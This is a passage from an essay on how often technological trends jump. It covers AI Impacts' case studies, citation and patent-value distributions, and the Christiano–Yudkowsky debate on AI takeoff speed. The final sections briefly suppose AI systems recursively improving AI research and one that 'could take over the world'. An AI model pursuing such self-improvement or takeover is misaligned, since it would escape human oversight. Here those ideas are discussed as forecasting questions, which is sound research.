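The rate for modern trends like those in the study should therefore be higher than 0.1%. But the study selected promising cases, which is a reason to lower the estimate for an arbitrary trend. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

### Where jumps appeared, and where they didn't

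The clearest pattern is that jumps were more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends were closer to measuring how well a product did its job, such as the amount of cotton a worker could gin in a day. They had only two jumps in total, both of less than a century's progress.

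One possible explanation, from AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find many small ones. An army cares about the weight of its bombs, but it probably cares more about how much destruction it can afford. Single features may also be easier to measure. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value had no jumps, but they also had some of the worst data.

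A Google DeepMind report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cites Grace's investigation to argue that large jumps are rare in highly optimized fields. The difference between features and performance gives this claim some support. But Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question, so the investigation did not test the claim directly.

Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 also had a jump at the same time. Some of this overlap may come from the method. The researchers waited for two fast points before starting a new trend, so they would measure the beginning of a sudden enough acceleration as one or two jumps.

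A jump is also an unreliable sign of how long fast progress will last. The Egyptians raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The maximum intensity of artificial light had been growing by about half a percent a year until 1943, when a new kind of flash using argon gas put it about a thousand years ahead of that trend. Intensity then grew by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years, largely because of lasers. Grace did not count the argon flash as robust, so the list of ten omits one of the most important changes of pace in the study.

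Several famous inventions are missing too. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, but AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate in American cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", worked about as well when patients took it, although it was much more unpleasant. Penicillin's main advantage may have been that more people could tolerate treatment, which deaths and cases measure only indirectly.

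The evidence on the printing press is weaker. AI Impacts measured a jump in the number of books after its invention, but nearby centuries had jumps of similar size. The price of books also fell sharply, but it had done so not long before, when paper apparently replaced parchment. The clearest effect was faster growth in book production afterward. The data have only one point every fifty or a hundred years, so a sudden change within a single decade could easily have gone unnoticed.

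Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but this jump wasn't robust either. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 seem to have been more than a thousand years ahead, perhaps only because the records of other early gins are lost. American cotton production grew as fast before Whitney's invention as after it. Transatlantic cable capacity and particle accelerator energy also improved without jumps, as did the study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition.

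### How far can we trust the figures?

AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because the way it chose trends favored those with jumps. Readers who suggest dramatic inventions are unlikely to suggest the many products that improved predictably by 2% a year. The bound is loose partly because the researchers examined only part of some trends' history and could have missed jumps outside that period.

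Missing data can create false jumps as well as hide real ones. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, argue that in a field that improves quickly, a few lost records can make steady progress look sudden. They concluded that no known results showed statistically reliable jumps in performance. They based this conclusion on a review of other people's work, since their own study was about identifying important patents, and wrote it before AI Impacts published most of its cases.

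Their objection applies well to the early cotton gins, but not to nuclear weapons. AI Impacts checked that no earlier explosive was more powerful than the best one in its data, and no plausible gap in the records could hide a gradual climb from 2 to 4,500. Still, AI Impacts did not test any of its jumps statistically. A researcher looked at each trend and judged whether the departure was clear. Grace expected many small errors in the data, but said she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

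The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the assumed trend, and not only for ships. Sempere looked at the fastest trip around the world. He compared a straight-line trend in travel time with a straight-line trend in its logarithm, which treats each halving of the time as equal progress:

| Year | New method | Years ahead, using time | Years ahead, using log time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | Liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
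| 1931 | Aircraft | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft | 1 | 27.5 |

The first human spaceflight is either right on trend or almost three decades early, depending on how the trend is fitted. Fitting the logarithm of trip times makes more sense, because a straight line fitted to the times themselves would eventually predict negative ones. Even so, Sempere considered only the aircraft figures reasonably reliable, because he had good data only from 1870 to 1961.

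### Sempere's fifty technologies

In 2020 Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by using lists compiled without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, ranging from aviation to roller coasters. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the actual or possible jumps as big, including those in aviation, printing, radar and aluminium production.

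To compare this with AI Impacts' 32%, Sempere assumed that a third of the 12 would turn out to be large and robust on closer inspection, which gives about 4 in 50, or 8%. The AI Impacts study gives this assumption a little support. According to someone who worked on it, the study covered seven of the technologies in his top category and found large, robust jumps in three. Using three sevenths instead of a third would raise the estimate to about 5 in 50, though seven cases are too few to choose between the two.

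Both estimates are well below AI Impacts' 32%, even though Sempere counted whole technologies, which should jump more often than individual trends. Aviation, for example, could make his list through a jump in speed, range, altitude or cost. This suggests that selection raised AI Impacts' figure a good deal.

Sempere's sample was more neutral, but his judgements were much quicker. He mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and decided whether progress seemed to have jumped, often without any measurements. In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) rated a method of copying DNA as a big jump because it was a revolutionary technique that made many others possible, which is a claim more about importance than about a trend. He rated chromatography, a way of separating mixtures, as probably smooth, but noted that he knew little about the field. He also suspected that his interest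 in jumps made him too ready to see them.

He also estimated a yearly rate. For 11 of the technologies with big jumps, he counted the years from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, until the first jump. The average was 88 years, which implies a rate of roughly 1% a year for a technology that jumps at some point. If about a tenth of technologies do so, the overall rate is around 0.1% a year. This matches AI Impacts' figure, but partly by luck, because AI Impacts selected promising trends, which raised its rate, and included long periods before 1750, which lowered it.

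### Larger studies of records

Grace wanted to know what a more random sample would show. Two studies from 2026 have far more data than AI Impacts did, but neither measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examined 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including superconductors, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. It counted how many attempts it took to break each record. Most attempts fell within long stretches without a record, while new records tended to come in clusters. The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take. Superconductors followed this pattern after 1986, with a burst of discoveries and then decades of very little progress. But the study counts every improvement as a record, whether it is tiny or as large as YBCO, so it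 can't show how often records are far ahead of a trend.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) measures the size of advances in electronic components, using 1.74 million product records from two distributors. It focuses on 29 features, such as memory speed. For each feature, the paper tracks the level that only about the best 1% of a year's new products reached. It counts an advance when that level exceeded its previous high by more than 26% from one observation to the next, usually a year later. Of 63 runs of such advances, 49 lasted a single year. On average, the first year of an advance supplied 79% of the improvement over three years, whereas steady progress would give 33%.

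Some of that difference comes from the method. Every three-year period starts with an unusually good year, so the first year would account for more than a third of the gain even if progress varied at random. The researchers also chose the 29 features by hand. And a 26% gain is about 23 years of progress for a feature that normally improves by 1% a year, but little more than one year for a feature that improves by 20%. The results are good evidence that product features often improve in steps, but most of these steps could be far smaller than the jumps on AI Impacts' list.

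M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether the steps were predictable. For 204 features, they tried to predict each year's advances from the feature's own history, then added twenty indicators of what manufacturers were selling, such as how many products were close to the best. Adding the indicators made the predictions worse in 15 of 19 test years.

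## Does most of the value of innovation come from a few large advances or many small ones?

A sudden jump in memory speed may be worth a great deal or almost nothing, so counting jumps can't show where the value of innovation comes from. Robin Hanson holds that most of the value usually comes from many small innovations, though he accepts exceptions such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. He argues that most tools are useful for only a few purposes, so if a typical innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will be small.

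In 2018 Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that an AI team that found one huge advance might leap far ahead of its rivals. If progress instead comes in many small pieces, different teams will find different pieces, and no team is likely to get far ahead. He therefore expects that once AI can replace most workers, the rapid change that follows will come from many systems of similar ability.

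His conclusion about teams requires only that no single advance supplies a large part of the total value, which can be true even when a small minority of advances supplies most of it.

### Hanson's citation test

Hanson reasoned that bigger advances attract more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citations. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of the overall pattern. But he said he would change his mind if citations in recent machine learning were much more unequal than in other fields.

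He based the test on a finding that citations are about equally unequal in different fields. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year. By this measure, an aerospace engineering article with 20 citations (3.5 times the average) did better than a developmental biology article with 100 (2.6 times the average). After this rescaling, articles from 14 fields followed nearly the same lognormal curve, which means that the logarithm of their rescaled citations had a normal distribution, with a variance, σ², of about 1.3.

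The share of all citations that goes to the top 1% of articles on such a curve is

Φ(σ − 2.33),

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With σ = √1.3 = 1.14, the share is about 12%. The one computer science category in the sample had the same variance as the fields combined, but it contained only 704 articles, all from 1999.

Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked 184 fields and found the match less exact. If all fields shared one curve, about 10% of each field's articles would rank in the top 10% overall. The share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood. It fell outside 9 to 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Uncited articles caused much of the difference.

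According to *Science of science* (2022), a later rescaling made the citation distributions of nearly all fields match. However, it also raised citation counts to an empirically estimated power, which stretches or shrinks the gap between highly cited and rarely cited articles. Fields that match after this adjustment may therefore have differed beforehand in how concentrated their citations were in a few articles.

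More recent data suggest that citations in computer science have become more unequal. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined 7.2 million papers in the field. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 when a few papers have nearly all of them. It rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It has since fallen slightly.

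For a lognormal distribution, the Gini coefficient is 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.69 would increase the top 1%'s share from about 13% to 19%. Anesthesiology, the most unequal field that Radicchi and colleagues examined, would have a coefficient of about 0.66. On this rough comparison, computer science went from fairly typical to slightly more unequal than any field they examined.

The comparison is rough because Lu and colleagues counted the citations that papers of any age received each year, while Radicchi and colleagues followed papers from a single year. Lu and colleagues also left out papers that received no citations in a given year. When most of the remaining papers have only one or two citations, the coefficient can't be very high, so it may rise simply because researchers cite more.

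Evidence from within AI points the same way. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked at 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences. Citations became more concentrated between 2010 and 2019, and were generally most concentrated in machine learning. The fitted power-law exponents average about 1,200 for machine learning, which is far too large to interpret, so only the direction of the result is useful. These findings count somewhat against Hanson, who expected nothing unusual. But he asked for evidence that machine learning was *much* lumpier, and a rise from 13% to 19% is fairly modest.

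Hanson also noted that the test could fail if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. The best paper of the year would then attract about the same share of citations whether it contained a minor improvement or a revolution, and all fields would look alike. He thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness. But researchers also tend to cite papers that already have many citations. If they do this in every field, it could produce similar citation curves in fields with very different kinds of progress.

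### How much are the best inventions worth?

Money is a more direct measure of value, and it is much more unequal. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, brought together data on patents, new companies and drugs:

| Innovations | Share of value in the top 10% | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| 772 German patents that owners kept to full term | 88% | 0.87 |
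| 118 groups of patents licensed by Harvard | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patents licensed by six American universities | about 92% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups with venture capital, two samples | 59–62% | 0.90–0.97 |
| New drugs, 1970s and 1980s | 48–55% | 1.22–1.36 |

The tail index, α, describes how quickly innovations become rarer as their value increases. In a power law, the number of innovations worth at least *V* is proportional to *V*^(−α). Innovations worth at least ten times as much are about five times as rare if α is 0.7, and 10,000 times as rare if α is 4.

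In another sample, the researchers imagined investing $1,000 in each of 110 high-technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995, the investments would have been worth about $535,000. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, accounted for 39% of that.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, applied the same kind of analysis to financial returns and patent citations. They found a tail index of about 0.7 for returns but 3 to 5 for citations. This supports a milder version of the objection to Hanson's test. If more valuable inventions always get more citations, and the index for citations is 4, then citations must grow as value to the power 0.7/4, or 0.175. An invention worth a thousand times as much as another would get only about three times as many citations. Citations would depend on an invention's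 value as well as its rank, but they would greatly understate differences in value.

The link between citations and patent value is also very noisy. *The Value of European Patents*, based on a large survey, reports that citations and three other indicators together explained only 2.7% of the variance in patent value. Similar citation curves are therefore weak evidence that advances in different fields are equally lumpy.

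### What share does the top 1% supply?

The same survey put the average European patent at over €3 million and the median at about a tenth of that. In a lognormal distribution, the average divided by the median is e^(σ²/2). Setting this equal to 10 gives σ = 2.15, and the formula used for citations gives the top 1% of patents

Φ(2.15 − 2.33) = 43% of the value.

For a pure power law with α above 1, the top 1% supplies

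0.01^(1 − 1/α).

With α = 1.36, the slope among the most valuable drugs of the 1980s, this is 30%. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, so the formula no longer applies, but we can still calculate what a typical sample of 10,000 innovations would look like.

| Distribution | Example | Top 1% | Largest single innovation out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1.14 | Citations | 12% | 0.4% |
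| Lognormal, σ = 2.15 | European patents | 43% | 4% |
| Power law, α = 1.36 | Slope for 1980s drugs | 30% | 3% |
| Power law, α = 0.7 | Slope for financial returns | about 90% | about a third |

The citation curve supports Hanson fairly well, since the top 1% of articles gets only 12% of citations and the bottom 90% gets more than half. The patent curve contradicts his claim that most value comes from small innovations, because the top 10% would supply about 80% of the value. It still fits his conclusion about teams if there are thousands of innovations, because even the best one supplies only about 4%. Both the claim and the conclusion fail in the last row, where one invention could be worth half as much as all the others put together.

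Researchers disagree about which of these curves describes the most valuable inventions. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, found that a lognormal fitted German patents best. Silverberg and Verspagen agree that the distributions look lognormal overall, but argue that extreme values are too common for a lognormal. The dispute concerns the few most valuable inventions, which matter most for whether a single team could get far ahead. A power law with α = 0.7 can't continue forever, since no invention can be worth more than the entire economy, but researchers can't tell from the data where it stops.

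Financial returns may also exaggerate how unequal the advances themselves are. A company's profits depend on its marketing, timing and market size as well as its invention. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the total benefit from their innovations, so differences in profit may reflect differences in how much they could keep. Patent data also leave out the many small improvements that nobody patents. In the early 1960s, John Enos found that introducing new oil-refining processes had cut costs by about 1.5% a year, while improving those processes afterwards had cut them by about 4.5% a year.

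### Railways, steam and electricity

Economic historians have estimated how much whole technologies added to the economy, which avoids judging each invention by its profits. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel estimated that moving the farm goods of 1890 by river, canal and wagon instead of by rail would have cost an extra amount equal to about 2.7% of national output, less than a normal year's growth at the time. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016) reached a similar figure of 3.2% from the effect of railways on the value of farmland.

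Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later estimated a far larger loss without railways, roughly a quarter of output. Fogel's method assumes that labour and capital released from transport would be about as productive elsewhere. Hornbeck and Rotemberg allowed for places where extra workers and machines produced much more than they cost, and found that railways had helped manufacturing expand there. The finding that even railways hardly mattered therefore depends on how efficiently the rest of the economy worked.

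Railways also consisted of many inventions. In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. He was speaking from memory and gave no figures.

For steam power, the striking result is the delay. Nicholas Crafts (2004) estimated how many percentage points steam added each year to the growth of British labour productivity:

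| Period | Points added per year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

James Watt patented his much more efficient steam engine in 1769, and his firm controlled the patent until 1800. For those three decades, one company had the legal right to the best version of one of the most important technologies in history. The firm made good money, but steam added almost nothing to national growth in that time. If we multiply steam's annual contribution to growth in each period by the length of the period, about 96% of its contribution up to 1910 came after 1830. This is good evidence for Hanson's view that a major invention need not put its owner far ahead of everyone else.

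Electricity spread faster, but its benefits also came late. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) notes that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations, and did not reach half until about 1920. Many factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the work. David found that growth in this kind of motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

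Delays this long can make even a large invention look smooth in economic data.

### Would the improvements have been worth anything without the founding invention?

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), distinguished macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, which improve and adapt existing techniques. He thought microinventions were far more common and accounted for most gains in productivity. But he thought that without new macroinventions, microinventions would eventually bring smaller and smaller gains.

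The steam engine shows how closely large and small advances depend on each other. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712. By Robert Allen's account, early versions burned about 45 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. Decades of adjustments brought this down to about 18 pounds, Watt's separate condenser to about 9, and later improvements to about 2 or less in the best engines of the late nineteenth century. Fuel use halved about four and a half times, and Watt's condenser accounted for one of those halvings. All of these improvements depended on Newcomen's original engine.

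People can look at the same history and disagree about where the value came from because they assign credit differently. Suppose a founding invention is worth 10 by itself, and a hundred later improvements add 1 each, for a total of 110. If we credit each invention with what it added when it arrived, the founding invention supplied about 9% of the value. If we instead credit it with everything that would be lost without it, it supplied all 110, because there would have been nothing to improve. Hanson's claim is true only by the first method.

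The loss also depends on how soon someone else would have made the same invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Without Bell, the telephone might have arrived only slightly later. A founding invention can therefore be essential to everything built on it without giving its inventor a lasting lead, especially if rivals are close behind and most of the useful improvements are still to come.

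Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) looked for influential inventions by comparing the texts of American patents since 1840. They rated a patent highly if it was unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones, and called the top 10% breakthroughs. Because they fixed the share at 10%, it can't be used to measure how lumpy innovation is, but the timing of the breakthroughs is more informative. Breakthroughs came in waves, with peaks in the late nineteenth century, the 1920s and 1930s, and the decades after 1980, and productivity tended to grow faster after the number of breakthroughs rose.

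### When do many advances add up to smooth progress?

Adding up many independent advances gives a fairly smooth total because unusually good and bad luck tend to cancel. Suppose that a field makes about *n* advances a year, at random times, and that their sizes follow a lognormal distribution. The standard deviation of a year's progress, as a fraction of the average year, is

√(e^(σ²)/*n*).

If advances are as unequal in size as citation counts, a field's yearly progress typically fluctuates by 19% with a hundred advances a year and by about 2% with 10,000. If they are as unequal as European patent values, the fluctuations are 100% and 10%. Progress in the larger field is fairly smooth in both cases, but with advances as unequal as patent values, the smaller field would have some years with very little progress and others with several times the average.

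Fluctuations average out more slowly under a power law. With α = 1.36, having a hundred times as many advances reduces the typical fluctuation by a factor of about 3.4, instead of 10. If α is below 1, adding more advances doesn't help, because a larger sample is also likely to contain a larger extreme value. With α = 0.7, the total averages about 3.3 times the largest advance, however many there are. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) warn governments and investors that even a large number of projects will not remove most of this uncertainty. The technology costs that Farmer and Lafond studied had few extreme shocks, which suggests that such heavy tails in profits don't usually carry over to the performance of a technology.

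The calculation also assumes that the advances are independent, and the waves of breakthrough patents suggest that some of them arrive together.

Advances also don't always add up one at a time. Hanson points out that a big idea usually needs many small matching ones before it works well, which spreads its benefits over time. But the same dependence can produce a jump when nothing works until the last piece is in place. A reader of Overcoming Bias gave the example of the atomic bomb, where many separate improvements each added nothing to explosive power until together they produced a working device with a yield of about 20 kilotons. *Lumpiness*, a wiki page on Hanson's use of the term, makes the same objection about AI, arguing that small insights could improve it little most of the time, then cross a threshold that makes it suddenly far more capable.

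The page also raises the question of why AI would have to be lumpier than other fields for one team to leap ahead. Whether it would depends on how many advances matter. If the values of AI advances are as unequal as those of European patents, the largest advance will typically supply about 4% of the total value if AI needs 10,000 advances, and about a quarter if it needs only a hundred. Whether a quarter is enough for a decisive lead depends on how long the team can keep the advance to itself.

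## What makes a trend jump, and would general AI be such a case?

A trend can jump when many small advances carry a technology past a threshold. Other jumps have come from newly discovered physics, a burst of spending, work on a goal that nobody had bothered to pursue, or a rival technology that improved faster. People who disagree about whether general AI will arrive suddenly are partly disagreeing about whether any of these will happen to it.

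### Why trends have jumped

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a new physical effect. TNT releases energy stored in the bonds between atoms, while a nuclear bomb releases the far larger amounts stored in atomic nuclei. That difference explains why the jump was so large, and no improvement to TNT could have closed it. But as Grace notes, the bomb was unusual in other ways too. A nuclear chain reaction has a threshold, because it needs a critical mass of material. The Manhattan Project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. That spending probably explains why the jump came as early as 1945.

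AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, may be a clearer example of a jump due to spending. In a published debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Christiano said that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers. He estimated that AlphaGo's jump was equal to a few years of progress, and guessed that playing strength would look fairly smooth if plotted against research spending. He admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail.

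The Paris Gun seems to have set its altitude record because few people had wanted such a weapon. In 1918 the German army used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 25 miles. The previous record Grace could find was about one mile. The shells were small, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. These faults mattered less than usual because the army wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that engineers could have built something similar much earlier but had no reason to.

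A rival technology that improves faster doesn't cause a jump by itself. If rockets fly a little higher each year and eventually overtake guns, the altitude record starts to rise faster from then on. Grace thinks rockets may have changed the pace of the land speed record in this way. For the record to jump, something has to keep the rival from competing until it is already well ahead.

### Crossing the Atlantic

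Early aircraft lacked the range to compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. Grace estimates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But the first aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required flying about 1,600 miles. For sixteen years aircraft got faster without affecting the record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in 1919, they averaged 106 knots, which AI Impacts puts 351 years ahead of the trend.

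We can roughly reconstruct how someone might have forecast this. Suppose that the ship record stood at 26 knots and was rising in a straight line. If a gain of 80 knots was worth about 350 years, liners were gaining about 0.23 knots a year. Aircraft had gained 80 knots in 16 years, or about 5 a year. The size of the coming jump was therefore

years ahead = (aircraft speed − ship speed) / 0.23,

where the aircraft speed is the one expected when range reaches 1,600 miles. A forecaster who expected this five years too early would have predicted a speed of 81 knots and a jump of 55/0.23, or about 240 years. The date would have been wrong, but the record would still have been due for an enormous leap.

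This reconstruction uses hindsight, because the line for aircraft speed ends at the 1919 flight itself. Still, people expected the crossing. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for it before the First World War.

Missiles repeated the pattern in 1957, and the speed of rockets gave the warning. A ballistic missile's speed determines its range, because it coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees, the most efficient angle, covers a distance *d* at a horizontal speed of √(*g* × *d*/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, or 2,575,000 metres, this is

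√(9.8 × 2,575,000 / 2) = 3,550 metres per second, or about 6,900 knots.

According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, any speed above 2,314 knots would have been more than a century ahead of the trend. By the same formula, a missile traveling at that speed would have come down after about 180 miles. To prevent the jump, aircraft would have had to become several times faster beforehand.

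A forecaster who looked only at past crossings would have missed both jumps. Predicting them required following each new technology's own trend and knowing what threshold it had to reach, which was set by the known width of the Atlantic. This kind of forecast is much harder for AI, even if every measure of its ability improves steadily, because nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it can, say, run its own research.

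### Would a slightly worse AI come first?

Christiano expects AI to give more warning than the bomber did. In his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over a full four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so the world would already be changing very fast before growth reached 100% a year.

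He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and that it will have nearly as large an effect on growth and military power. Competition makes this more likely. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then spending half as much six months earlier on one that could merely transform it was almost certainly worthwhile, because the owner would have made enormous profits in those six months.

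Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would probably come first, but not that it would have nearly the same effect, because a predecessor can contain 95% of the technology and do almost nothing. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining. Whether a reaction sustains itself depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 produces about 22 billion.

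Christiano has a good reply based on the same arithmetic, because growth is slow just above the threshold. With a factor of 1.001, the neutrons take 693 generations to double, and with 1.0001 they take nearly 7,000. Christiano suggested that even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could improve itself with a little engineering, only far too slowly to matter. He thought the important moment would come when AI overtook human researchers. It would then be improving AI about as fast as they were, so he expected its impact to double in about a year instead of a few weeks.

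How much warning this gives depends on how long each round of improvement takes. A neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, while in Christiano's scenario AI research starts at the pace of human laboratories. But he described AI doubling the speed of all AI research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year.

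Yudkowsky also doubted that AI's growing abilities would show up in economic statistics. In 2021 he observed that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so faster design would add little. Dangerous AI could therefore arrive while the economy was still growing normally. Christiano thought the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build more factories, solar panels and computers. But he accepted that a very sudden change was likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, people at first could not or would not use it to speed up AI research, and this later changed.

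They also disagreed about whether investors would fund the right approach. Yudkowsky argued that investors could spend a trillion dollars on AI and overlook the approach that works. He compared the cost of the Wright Flyer with everything people were spending on travelling machines. Christiano expected general AI to come from the technology that was already earning trillions, because all uses of machine learning rely on much the same methods. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

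### How unlikely is a jump by default?

*Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018), published the same day as Christiano's essay, introduced a collection of arguments for expecting a jump near the development of AGI. The collection pairs each argument with the best reply AI Impacts could find. It concludes that large jumps are very rare by default and that none of the arguments specific to AI is compelling, though it treats the question as open.

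One argument for expecting a jump from general AI is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring a huge gain at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are still rare. Another argument is that once somebody has built one AGI, they can quickly run a vast number of copies. But other software, such as audio players, can also be copied this way, and a new audio player usually replaces a slightly worse one that also had many copies. Copying can make an existing jump matter more, but AI Impacts doesn't see how it could create one.

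A third argument is that steady technical progress can cross a point where its value suddenly rises. AI Impacts replies that spending would rise too, and illustrates this with an imaginary gun. Suppose guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that reached 500 would be a hundred times more useful. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make one. Bullet speed might then jump, but buyers would pay so much more that they got little extra value for their money. Nuclear weapons roughly fit this pattern, since they were not clearly cheaper for their power.

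The gun example works only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance. Grace later noted that developing nuclear weapons seems to have been worth a huge effort before people understood that such weapons were possible. If nobody recognises what would make an AI general, investors can't spend enough beforehand to offset the gain.

Yudkowsky made a broader complaint against Christiano that also applies here. Someone could write the opposite essay, assuming a sudden change and finding possible flaws in each argument for a gradual one. Finding such flaws only returns the reader to the default assumption, so the conclusion depends heavily on what that assumption is.

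Grace's own estimate of the chance of a large jump rose with the larger study in 2020, since AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress by 2018. Her average of one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years is useful for estimating the chance of a jump in a particular year. If we assume that AI will pass the human level at some time, and ask whether a large jump will carry it through, the better figure is the share of progress that came from such jumps, about 14%.

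The 14% figure is probably too high, because AI Impacts looked for trends with jumps. Sempere estimated that 8% of technologies have had a jump, a quarter of AI Impacts' 32%. Scaling 14% down by the same factor gives 3.5%. A chance between 3% and 14% is low but not negligible, and fairly modest evidence about AI could raise it a good deal.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most important example comes from human evolution rather than technology. In his view, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that people have, but less than 10% of our effect on the world. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants. He infers that a fairly small change to a chimp-like mind can produce many new abilities at once. AI researchers might stumble on a similar change.

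Christiano replied that evolution did not select animals for usefulness. Features that nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly, as altitude did with the Paris Gun. AI developers want their systems to be useful. If general ability helps, they will try to build it in early, even if doing so is slower or more expensive, so the first general systems will be weak. AI Impacts adds that people may owe much of their success to language and shared inventions rather than to much greater individual intelligence.

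A reader commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* asked whether simple changes to chimpanzees would make them much better at accumulating culture. If not, our ancestors went through a sharp transition, and we should expect something similar as developers train larger AI systems. If such changes do exist, they may not have appeared sooner because evolution wasn't selecting for them. In that case, Christiano's reply depends on AI developers finding the simple, powerful changes early, and AlphaGo suggests that they may not when few people are working on a problem.

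Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that the first general AI would be less sophisticated than a human mind, but he didn't think this meant there would be years of warning. Developers could give the system a hundred times more computing power, something evolution could not quickly do for a brain. It might also start with abilities our ancestors lacked, such as writing code.

### Inside views on both sides

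Christiano's side and Yudkowsky's both rely on judgements about how AI works, as the longer discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues held in September and October 2021 shows. Without that discussion, Christiano's side can look as though it relies on history while Yudkowsky's relies on a theory of intelligence.

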